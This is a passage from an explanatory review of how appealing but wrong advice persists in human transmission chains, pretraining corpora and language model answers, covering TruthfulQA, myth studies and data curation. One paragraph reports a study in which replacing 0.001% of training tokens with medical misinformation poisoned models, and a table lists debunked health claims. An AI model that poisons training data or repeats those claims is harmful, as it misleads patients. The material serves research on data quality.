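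By the fourth generation, people with coloured plants were spending about 97 points on average, close to what colour matching requires. But someone who used all 16 units and picked their colours at random would spend 96, so the average can't show which strategy people were using. The individual solutions are more informative. Among the 240 that participants with coloured plants passed on, the two most common both matched colours, and together they appeared 53 times. With grey plants, the two most common solutions used only blue nutrients and appeared 13 times. The grey chains were moving towards the optimal solution but mostly had not reached it, since only six people in the grey group passed it on.

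### Why choosing successful advisers was not enough

The researchers had predicted that people with coloured plants would pay less attention to scores when choosing an adviser. Instead, they chose the highest scorer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for people with grey plants and 33% expected by chance. Only one of the groups clearly benefited from favouring high scorers.

The researchers' explanation is that people with coloured plants produced too little variety for this preference to have much effect. If all three advisers match colours, a newcomer who picks the best of them still learns from someone who matches colours. People with coloured plants tried an average of 4.61 different solutions in their six rounds, compared with 5.43 for people with grey plants. Across the whole coloured group, 52.4% of solutions were unique, compared with 77.8% in the grey group. The coloured group's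 messages were also longer and more similar in meaning.

Luck made the scores a poor guide even when the advisers differed. The random number applies to the whole field, so a person who feeds all nine plants can score up to 360 points more in one round than in another without changing anything. The optimum is only 80 points better than colour matching, so in a single round a colour-matcher would outscore someone using the optimum 30% of the time. An adviser who had found the optimum would have the highest score only 55% of the time if the other two matched colours. Luck helps explain why a mistake that lost people 80 points a round was so hard to notice, but not why the groups differed, because people with grey plants faced the same luck.

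It is less clear whether the colours or the advice narrowed people's search. The researchers suggest that advice about colour matching kept later participants close to that solution. Yet in the earlier manuscript, the gap in exploration between the groups was about the same size in every generation, including the first, which had received no advice. Among people with coloured plants, those who inherited a colour-matching solution varied their own solutions somewhat less than the others, but chance could explain this. The colours probably narrowed the search more than the advice did. All of these analyses were exploratory, so they are better for suggesting a mechanism than for confirming one.

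Written advice can influence what people try in other tasks. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 200 people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving four weights. Some of them first read a misleading theory by an earlier participant. After five trials with accurate feedback, 30% of these readers presented that theory as their own, while nobody did in the group that had read no theory. The readers tried about as many different settings as everyone else, but mostly settings that fitted what they had read. The theory had little natural appeal, since only one of the 40 people in the no-theory group had proposed it before the trials began. A mistake can survive because it looks right or because somebody wrote it down, and the plant experiment does not fully separate these two causes.

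Another possible explanation is that participants matched colours because they reasonably assumed the game's designers had coloured the plants for a purpose. Some participants advised the opposite strategy, using only colours that a plant did not contain, which suggests that colour drew their attention whether or not matching felt right. A third group, with coloured plants but nutrients that differed only by a letter, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

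The experiment tested only one kind of appeal, visual similarity, in one task over four generations. Colour-matching advice became slightly less common after the second generation, so it might have disappeared in longer chains. But outside the laboratory, results often arrive more slowly and are harder to interpret than a score on a screen, so an appealing mistake would last longer.

### Chains that did improve

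Video games are easier to learn from than the plant task. A player who touches a monster and dies has learnt something definite, whereas a low score in the plant task might only be bad luck. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, had 80 people play ten unfamiliar games in chains of eight generations. Players had two lives in each game, then edited the message they had received and passed it on. Each generation won about 1.5 more levels in total than the one before. When someone failed at a game that their predecessor had mastered, the next player often did well again, because the message still contained the useful advice.

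*Language and Experience* (2025) repeated this design with computer agents for ten generations. The agents improved, though not steadily, in every game they had not mastered from the start. When more than one strategy could win, a message that described only one could steer later agents away from the others, and performance sometimes dropped.

Chains can improve even when there is nothing to understand. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*, by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, reports two experiments with 900 people. In one condition, participants set four sliders, and a computer had assigned the payoffs at random. The average payoff, which could not exceed 40 pence a trial, still rose by about a penny per generation because people kept settings that happened to pay well. Each setting always paid the same amount, so one try was enough to learn its payoff.

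The closest precedent for the plant result is *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021), an experiment with virtual arrowheads. Each participant saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds, rebuilt it from memory, tested four variations and submitted a final design for a score. Another 250 people only rebuilt arrowheads, without being scored, and the researchers used their average design to estimate the shape people find natural. They then varied how far the highest-scoring design was from this shape. Chains of participants averaged 950 points out of 1,000 when the two were closest and 856 when they were farthest apart, and scores stopped rising after about three generations.

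Thompson and Griffiths had predicted this from a model in which a chain comes to rest at

resting design = natural design + β × (best design − natural design),

where β lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when people copy more exactly, have weaker preconceptions or learn more from their own trials. In the experiment β was about a third. If the best arrowhead was 30 pixels longer than the natural one, a typical chain would settle on a design about 10 pixels longer and stay there. The resting design is an attractor, and people's expectations and the rewards jointly determine where it lies.

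Participants in the arrowhead chains had only one predecessor, and Thompson and Griffiths left open whether a choice among several would weaken the bias. In the plant experiment, people could choose among several predecessors and mostly chose sensibly. They could also look at the inherited solution whenever they liked, but the appeal of some solutions still limited their progress.

### How much agreement is worth

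Saral and colleagues found that by the fourth generation, the messages in the grey group were about as similar to one another as those in the coloured group. Advice to favour blue nutrients had become common in the grey group, while the coloured group most often recommended matching colours. A reader with only the messages could not have told from the level of agreement which group had the better advice.

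Knowing that many of the writers had never been in contact would not have helped a reader judge the advice. One colour-matching solution appeared 38 times, too many to have come from only three of the separate chains. Rising popularity would not have been a safer guide, because colour-matching advice spread quickly over the first two generations.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the appeal of advice can weaken agreement as evidence that the advice is right. Suppose a piece of advice is as likely to be right as wrong, and each adviser independently recommends it with probability 0.8 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Three recommendations multiply the odds that it is right by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability from 50% to 98%. Now suppose the advice is so appealing that advisers recommend it with probability 0.7 even when it is wrong. Three recommendations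 then raise the probability to only 60%, and ten raise it to 79%. If all ten advisers copied one person, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single recommendation, which raises the probability to 53%.

People can also come to agree on something because it works. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* describes chains of people building spaghetti towers and paper planes whose designs became more alike over time, probably because people everywhere favoured the ones that worked. Builders can see how tall a tower is, but readers of written advice often have no such measure of how well it worked. The plant researchers tested this situation in an earlier version of their experiment, in which newcomers chose an adviser from the messages alone, without seeing scores. Neither group improved significantly, even with grey plants.

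Much of the advice in a text corpus also lacks a reliable record of its results. Thousands of writers in a corpus could therefore agree because the same idea appealed to all of them. The experiment did not test whether a language model would repeat such advice. The researchers used models only to analyse the messages, with GPT-5.1 checking the researchers' own sorting and a smaller model measuring how similar the messages were in meaning. A model that learnt to predict the coloured group's messages would presumably learn to recommend colour matching. But nobody in the chains knew the scoring rule, whereas a web corpus also contains writing by people who have tested the advice.

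## Folk advice and misinformation in pretraining text

Researchers can check whether a public corpus has more documents that repeat a piece of bad advice than documents that reject it. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, did this for twelve disputed or debunked medical claims. In Dolma, an open corpus of more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), supporting documents outnumbered opposing ones for only three claims. For the typical claim, about 30% of the documents that took a side supported it. The same three claims had majority support in RedPajama, another open corpus.

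| Claim | Share supporting, Dolma | Supporting documents, Dolma (estimate) | Share supporting, RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 66% | 330 | 54% |
| Fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 56% |
| Gerson therapy, a strict diet with coffee enemas, treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 57% |
| Antiperspirants cause breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 25% |
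| Ivermectin, a drug against parasites, treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 | 35% |
| Face masks lower the wearer's oxygen | 29% | 390 | 33% |
| Chelation, which removes metals from the blood, treats autism | 23% | 990 | 24% |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 0% |
| 5G phone networks cause COVID-19 | 13% | 7,000 | 4% |
| "Miracle mineral solution", a bleach, treats autism | 6% | 120 | 5% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 10% |

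To get these figures, Jia and colleagues searched for documents that contained both keywords of a claim, such as "fluoride" and "cancer". They kept up to 100 documents in which the keywords appeared within 200 characters of each other, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each one as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. For a share near one half, a sample of 100 documents has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the narrow majority for Gerson therapy in Dolma may be due to chance.

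Most of the twelve claims are famous, and famous falsehoods attract people who refute them. The three claims with the most documents supporting or rejecting them (on vaccines and autism, ivermectin, and 5G) all have support of 31% or less. Magnet therapy has the highest support, and only about 500 documents in Dolma support or reject it. The bleach remedy is also obscure but has very little support, so the pattern does not always hold.

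Nobody seems to have published a similar count for everyday advice about swimming, sleep or saving, or compared such a count with expert advice. The evidence that corpora overrepresent folk advice in general is therefore indirect.

### Searching trillions of words

*Infini-gram* (2024) introduces a search engine that counts how often a phrase occurs in a corpus without reading the whole text for every query, which would take far too long. The engine treats the corpus as one long string and, in advance, lists every position in it, sorted by the text that follows, as a dictionary sorts words by their letters. All occurrences of "wait an hour after eating" are therefore next to one another in the list. To count them, the engine finds the beginning and end of that block by repeatedly halving the list. Even for 4.6 trillion tokens, 43 halvings are enough to find either end.

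The count covers only the exact wording of the query. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which counted phrases in Dolma and another open corpus, the Pile, had to add up separate results for capitalised and lower-case forms and for straight and curly apostrophes. An exact-wording count would also miss a parent who writes "let your lunch go down first", which gives the swimming rule without any of its usual words. Searching for two keywords in the same document, as Jia and colleagues did, finds more wordings but also returns many pages where the words have nothing to do with each other.

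OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction, from a model's answer back to the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data are public. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also occur verbatim somewhere in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, which it identifies by multiplying together the frequencies of their words. An answer of average length, about 458 tokens, keeps 23.
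3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the question and answer as a whole.

OLMoTrace takes about four and a half seconds to link a model's answer to training documents that contain the same words. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model may have learnt the advice from other documents. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. If a model tells a parent to wait half an hour, OLMoTrace might highlight those words and link them to an article that calls the rule a myth.

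Exact matching also works badly when people reword what they pass on. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. Each new name broke up a stretch of matching text. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on how highly it ranked the true source. Folk advice probably poses a similar problem, since people often restate it in their own words.

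### Counting those for and against

A phrase count doesn't show how many passages assert a claim, refute it or do neither. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a search for the swimming rule finds 1,000 passages. Of these, 600 assert the rule, 150 refute it and 250 do neither, such as a scene in a novel where a character waits on a beach after lunch. The passages that assert the rule make up 60% of the total and 80% (600 of 750) of those that take a side.

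Suppose 80% of the passages in a corpus that discuss swimming after a meal advise waiting. Whether that is too much depends on the baseline. If 5% of experts would give this advice, the corpus overrepresents it sixteenfold relative to expert opinion. If 90% of parents believe it, the corpus underrepresents it relative to what parents believe. Someone deciding whether to wait needs the expert baseline, but surveys of experts on such questions are rare.

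Jia and colleagues chose claims that doctors reject, so the expert baseline for most of them is close to zero. By that standard, Dolma overrepresents even the microchip claim, although 96% of the documents that take a side on it are opposed. Overrepresentation alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. Dolma also contains some opposition to a well-established fact, the safety and effectiveness of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Of the documents that took a side on it, 17% were opposed, mostly because of personal anecdotes.

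Sorting passages by stance introduces errors, and refutations are the hardest to recognise. In *Exploiting stance hierarchies for cost-sensitive stance detection of Web documents* (2020), a program misclassified 34% of the documents that disagreed with a claim as agreeing with it. In one case, it failed to recognise the word "folklore" as a rejection of the claim. If the same error rate applied to the 150 invented refutations and nothing else, 51 of them would be counted as support, and the folk answer's share would rise from 80% to 87%.

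Newer programs are better but still make mistakes. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used a small GPT-5 model to label documents on eight policy issues. Its accuracy ranged from 69% on law and order to 85% on environmental protection.

Counts of real material differ on whether support for false claims is more common than opposition. *MythTriage* (2025) sorted videos about opioid addiction by their stance on eight myths about the condition. It found that 20% of the videos supported the myths, 30% opposed them and 51% did neither. Supporting videos therefore made up about 40% of those that took a side, and they outnumbered opposing videos for only one of the eight myths. But in *Integrating Stance Detection and Fact Checking in a Unified Corpus* (2018), which collected documents about claims that fact-checkers had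 examined, more documents agreed with the false claims than disagreed with them.

These results do not contradict one another, because the topics and the ways of collecting documents differed. Together, they make it unsafe to assume that a well-known myth dominates the text about it, or that refutations are in the majority because there are many debunking articles.

### How repetition affects what a model learns

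Language models are better at recalling facts that appear often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. The largest version of the model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000.

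Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also removed every document relevant to a sample of questions from a training corpus, about 30% of the total, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had once had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had had few. This is good evidence that training on the relevant documents improved the original model's answers.

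Later work found the same pattern early in training and in much larger models. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), researchers examined six successive versions of an OLMo model saved during its training. The link between a fact's frequency and the model's ability to recall it appeared early and grew stronger. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They summarised the results as

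quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the model, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for its frequency in training text. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. For the 16 models in the main analysis, model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Because the formula uses logarithms, what matters is how many times more text there is. In the middle of the range, ten times as many works on a topic raised the quality score by about 0.08.

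How often a fact appears in pretraining text now seems to affect how easily a model retrieves it more than whether the model has stored it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that preceded it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them when asked ordinary questions without a reasoning step before answering. Popular facts were only a few percentage points more likely than rare ones to be stored, yet often more than 25 points more likely to be recalled.

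A model may therefore have stored an uncommon correction and still give the common advice when someone asks a plain question. Calderon and colleagues did not test this directly, since each of their facts had a single right answer. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall without reasoning, so reasoning might also help them recall corrections.

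When a corpus contains competing answers, their balance seems to matter more than the amount of text. Jia and colleagues found that the share of documents supporting a claim predicted a model's tendency to repeat it better than the number of supporting documents did. Dolma contains about 140 times as many documents supporting a link between vaccines and autism as documents supporting magnet therapy. Yet the claims about magnet therapy and about fluoride and cancer were the only two that none of three older models trained on open corpora denied. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers twelve claims and a few small models, but it fits the idea that refutations in the training text have some effect.

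The political study by Ceron and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They scored each corpus's stance on an issue as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents in favour and O the number against. The invented swimming passages would score (600 − 150)/750 = 0.6. Across the eight issues, these scores correlated strongly with the positions that models took when asked (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Most of the models already showed this pattern before post-training. We cannot conclude from a correlation that the documents produced the positions, but the researchers chose three model families whose training data overlapped as little as possible, so one peculiar corpus is unlikely to explain the result.

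In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to spread medical errors.

This finding is compatible with the importance of balance. The Pile contains about 383 billion tokens, so 0.001% of it is about 3.8 million tokens, or 3,800 pages of 1,000 tokens each. Dolma is several times larger but has only about 500 documents that take a side on magnet therapy. A tiny fraction of a corpus can therefore make up most of its text on a narrow topic. Folk advice may make up most of the text on obscure subjects in the same way, without anyone having planted it.

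Training text can instil a belief that it rarely states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions was written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves, for example that they were incapable. Words naming the belief occurred in at most 1.2% of the reactions. Before training, the models chose answers expressing the belief 17% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterwards, they did so 31% to 41% of the time on kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how they would explain an event.

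Changing the setting of the reactions weakened this effect. When the researchers presented the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet, between half and two-thirds of the effect remained in the three models they tested.

Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self by fine-tuning pretrained models on a small, uniform set of examples. Pretraining corpora are far more mixed, and the effect weakened when the researchers added replies based on another belief. Even so, counting only explicit claims may miss text that matters. For example, a parent can convey the rule about waiting to swim after eating without stating it, by writing that the children sat on their towels until two o'clock because they had just had lunch.

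### How developers change the mix

Before training a model on web text, developers remove duplicates, discard pages they consider poor and give some sources extra weight. Each step can change how often a myth appears relative to its refutation, even though none involves checking whether a claim is true.

The table continues the invented example of the swimming rule. Removing copies cuts the 600 assertions to 330 and the 150 refutations to 130, because websites have copied the rule more often than its refutations. A quality filter then keeps half of the assertions and 90% of the refutations. Finally, the developers use each passage from an encyclopedia or journal three times. These passages are 15 of the remaining assertions and 60 of the remaining refutations.

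| Stage | Assertions | Refutations | Folk answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 600 | 150 | 80% |
| Copies removed | 330 | 130 | 72% |
| Quality filter applied | 165 | 117 | 59% |
| Encyclopedias and journals used three times | 195 | 237 | 45% |

The outcome depends on whether the people who assert the folk answer or those who refute it write in the style the filter favors. If the quality filter had instead kept 90% of the assertions and half of the refutations, the folk answer's share after filtering would have been 82%. CCNet, a widely used filter, carries this risk because it favors paragraphs that read like Wikipedia. According to the teaching page *Pretraining data curation*, its developers trained a simple word-prediction program on Wikipedia and used it to score paragraphs from the web. The filter keeps the paragraphs the program predicts well.

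Jia and colleagues found that the Dolma documents supporting disputed medical claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from research papers or medical encyclopedias. Giving research papers more weight would therefore probably reduce the share of these claims. Filtering for good style might not, because a polished sales page for magnetic bracelets may read more like Wikipedia than a rheumatologist's irritated forum reply does.

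Removing duplicates works best on text that people copy exactly. It would reduce the identical copies of a widely pasted Facebook message to one, but altered versions could survive, depending on how closely two texts must match to count as duplicates. It would remove almost none of the advice that thousands of people have put into their own words.

Some selection methods favour text that people like to share. OpenWebText, one of the corpora that Kandpal and colleagues examined, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Its selection therefore depended partly on the same social motives that influence what people post.

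Stricter quality filtering seems to change the balance of political opinion in training text only slightly. Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 3, a model trained first on a broad corpus and then on a smaller one that its developers had filtered more strictly for quality. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the broad corpus and by 1.66 to 1 in the smaller one.

There is also no evidence from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, that cleaning removes medical myths. Ten of the twelve claims that Jia and colleagues studied appeared in C4, and six of those had a higher share of support there than in Dolma. But several of the C4 figures come from only a few dozen documents, and C4 is older than Dolma, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the filter.

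Corpora also have similar content. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, the rankings correlated at 0.87 or higher for every pair. Developers are therefore unlikely to fill the gaps in one general web corpus by switching to another. Stranisci and Hardmeier note in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that researchers have done little to establish how harm-reduction filters affect vulnerable groups. Researchers have paid even less attention to how filters affect practical advice.

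### Why errors stay in the text

False claims have several advantages over their corrections. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. People who come to believe a claim this way may repeat it in writing, adding to the text that others read and that later models are trained on. A correction also starts later, since it responds to a claim already made.

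Corrections also spread unevenly. In Dolma, documents opposing the claim that vaccines contain microchips outnumber supporting ones by 24 to 1, while documents supporting magnet therapy outnumber opposing ones by about 2 to 1. Fact-checkers respond to claims that frighten public health officials, but few people feel the need to refute claims about harmless products such as magnetic bracelets.

The claim that vaccines cause autism shows how an error can outlast its source. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, but the retraction did not alter the news stories, blog posts and forum threads already written about it. The crawlers that gather web pages for a corpus collect whatever is still online. Pretraining data may therefore include an article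 from 2002 that confidently repeats the claim as readily as the retraction notice, and if the article is undated, nothing in it shows that it is outdated.

A corpus cannot include corrections published after its text was crawled. C4 contains nothing about COVID-19 because its developers collected it before the pandemic. Similarly, a corpus from 2009 could include Wakefield's paper but not its retraction.

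Old pages can also be overrepresented because crawlers collect them repeatedly. Most open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public web archive released in monthly snapshots. A page that stays online unchanged for five years could appear in up to sixty snapshots, whereas a correction published last month could appear in only one. Removing duplicates across snapshots eliminates this advantage.

False stories may also reach more people than true ones. In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published a study of about 126,000 true and false stories shared on Twitter by some three million people between 2006 and 2017. According to the summary in Brewminate's *The spread of true and false news online*, the most successful 1% of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) adds that false stories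 passed through longer chains of users and reached any given chain length faster.

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested whether falsehoods travel in a distinctive way, as these results seemed to suggest, in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). A cascade is the set of all reposts that follow from one original post. Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they contain, so they compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. Almost all the differences in shape and speed disappeared. According to Stanford News (2021), nobody could tell a true story from a false one by its pattern of spread if both had reached 100 people.

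The difference in cascade size remains in the reanalysis, and a slight difference in appeal could explain it. Suppose that each person who posts a true story prompts an average of 0.9 others to repost it. The average cascade then contains 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 people. If a false story spreads in the same way but prompts an average of 0.95 reposts per person, its average cascade contains 20 people.

People may repost a story without believing it. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) interprets the reanalysis as support for the view that people share news much as they share gossip, for social reasons that have little to do with truth. The Twitter data don't record what anyone believed, so this remains an interpretation. The advantage of false stories may not extend to other platforms. On Facebook during the 2020 US election, misinformation spread more slowly than other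 posts.

Reach on social media is an uncertain guide to what ends up in a corpus. A repost usually adds no new words, so a story that reached 100,000 people may appear only once after developers remove duplicates. Wide reach matters more if it prompts people to write new articles and comments, some of which will be corrections. Every false story in the Twitter data had prompted at least one correction, because the researchers relied on fact-checkers to identify false stories.

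## What models say about common misconceptions

A web corpus usually contains both a popular myth and its refutation, so a model trained on it has learnt to write either. How a user asks partly determines which one they get. Researchers have presented models with misconceptions (widely held beliefs that good evidence contradicts) as factual questions, as statements to judge true or false, and as assumptions hidden in a request for help. In most of the 2025 tests, models were good at judging whether myths were true but much worse at noticing the same myths inside a request for help, which is closer to how people ask for advice.

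### Questions that invite a false answer

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The answer from the largest model, which has 500 times as many parameters, was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

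Lin and colleagues call the second answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is highly probable given the text a model learnt from. They contrast it with mistakes that come from learning too little. For example, GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812, when the correct answer is 152,643. A model that predicted its training text better should make fewer such errors but produce more imitative falsehoods, because people write them.

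Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 questions in TruthfulQA to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. They chose questions that they expected some people to answer wrongly. Several concern folk advice about health, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 replied that it can help. For the first 437 questions, they tested candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded any that it consistently answered correctly. They used what they had learnt to write the other 380, which they did not test beforehand. The scores therefore show how models handle questions chosen to be difficult for them, and the models would probably have failed less often on ordinary questions.

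An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so even "no comment" passed. The best-performing model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's, so more than a third of its answers were true but uninformative. The human score came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet, so it reflects what someone can find out in a couple of minutes, a higher standard than what most people believe.

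Larger models were less truthful, as Lin and colleagues had predicted. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Small models scored better partly because they gave irrelevant answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where irrelevant answers weren't possible. That version scored models on the probability they assigned to the true answers.

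Lin and colleagues tested whether odd wording explained why larger models did worse. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. The GPT-Neo/J models also got worse with size, although nobody had selected the questions to be hard for them.

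These checks make imitation the most likely explanation, but none of them examined the training text. The explanation also seems at odds with the count by Jia and colleagues, in which documents rejecting famous medical myths mostly outnumbered those supporting them. Both findings may hold because a model predicts what follows a particular question, whatever the balance of the whole corpus. People who write about smashing a mirror often have the superstition in mind, and a refutation usually calls it a superstition, which the question did not do. The models also always printed the most probable next word, so a slightly higher probability was enough to produce the folk answer.

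### Higher scores on a flawed test

By January 2025, larger models no longer did worse. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, Stephanie Lin, James Chua and Owain Evans report that the most capable models often scored highest, and they judge that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Scores also seemed to rise with size among models that had only been pretrained. But these models scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training had made models much less likely to repeat misconceptions.

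Some of the improvement may have come from flaws in the test. Many researchers had used the multiple-choice version, in which several of the wrong answers could be paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker who picked the odd one out would often be right. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the new version than the old one, so the models had probably not been relying on such rules.

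In the two-answer version, an answer's style can also reveal whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple statistical program that measured six features of style, including negation, hedging and length, picked out true answers 68.9% of the time without access to the questions. Because the test is about false beliefs, the true answer will often be a denial, and a model that tends to contradict people will score well.

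The researchers removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to this pattern, leaving 476 of 790. The program did little better than chance on the remaining pairs. The ranking of 14 models changed only slightly (a rank correlation of 0.915 with the full test), so the flaw probably does not explain why some models do better than others, but it makes a model's absolute score hard to interpret.

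Leakage is another reason to doubt high TruthfulQA scores. The test's questions and answers have been public since 2021, and any crawler could have collected them for a training corpus. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how some models reproduce other tests from memory. The researchers gave four pretrained models a few solved examples and a new question, then let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions and answers from the same test. It reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test, this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of it. Across 20 tests, ERNIE's average score fell from 85 to 69 when the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong.

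TruthfulQA was not one of the 20 tests, so this is only a reason for suspicion. Lin, Chua and Evans also point out that developers may use TruthfulQA, or similar questions, as a target in post-training. Either way, a model could learn from the test itself that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, and we could then infer little from its correct answer about how it handles myths not on the test.

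### Judging popular psychology

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models to judge 50 statements from a 2009 book on myths in psychology. They included the claims that we use only 10% of our brains, that handwriting reveals personality and that it is better to let out anger than to hold it in. The models had to answer "True" or "False" before explaining. For comparison, Koopman and Zuccon used an earlier survey of 150 psychology students, in which junior students believed 63% of the myths and senior students 51%.

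All four models accepted far fewer myths than the students did. The researchers then gave the models a passage to read with each statement. In one condition, the passage was the top result of a search through a general collection of web pages. In two others, the model had written the passage itself. In one of these it was told to explain why the statement was a myth, and in the other to argue that it was true.

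| Model | Statement alone | With a web passage | With its own passage against the myth | With its own passage for the myth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 16% | 8% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 22% | 20% | 0% | 65% |
| Llama 4 (17B) | 8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 10% | 0% | 51% |

The figures are the percentages of myths that each model called true. Each of the 50 statements counts for two percentage points, so the web passages changed the result by one myth for Llama 3.3 and Gemini, in opposite directions. They helped GPT-4o and Llama 4 more.

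Koopman and Zuccon take the fourth column as evidence that the models already had the knowledge to refute the myths. This is plausible and fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they fail to recall when asked plainly. But the models had been told that each statement was a myth, and they may also be able to write a fluent refutation of a true statement. The last column shows that three of the four models were easily swayed by a one-sided passage, even one they had just written themselves.

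A more basic weakness is that every correct answer in the study was "False", so a model that rejected all sweeping statements about the mind would have had a perfect score. A few of the items are also debatable, such as the claims that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and that criminal profiling helps solve cases, so answering "True" to them is not clearly a mistake. The gap between models and students is too large for a few doubtful items to explain, but the comparison would have been more convincing if the study had mixed true statements in with the myths.

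In another study, models did worse than people. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) tested 178 people in Spain and May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 16 myths and 14 facts about autism. The people were wrong 36.2% of the time and the models 44.8%. Most participants had a university degree, and about a fifth were close to someone with autism.

The models did better on myths that scientists have often refuted in print, such as the claim that screens cause autism, than on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives, such as the claim that they have no empathy. One would expect this if models depend on refutations in their training text. But the comparison between people and models is shaky because the two were scored differently. The researchers counted a person as believing a myth only if they agreed with it, so an undecided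 person made no error. They converted the models' responses into percentages of agreement, which may have counted a hedged answer as partly wrong. The difference in scoring could easily account for an overall gap of under nine points.

### A lesson plan for "visual learners"

Research has repeatedly found that pupils do not learn better when lessons match their preferred style, such as visual or auditory. Yet in one survey, 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers believed that they do. This belief is a neuromyth, a misconception about the brain and how people learn.

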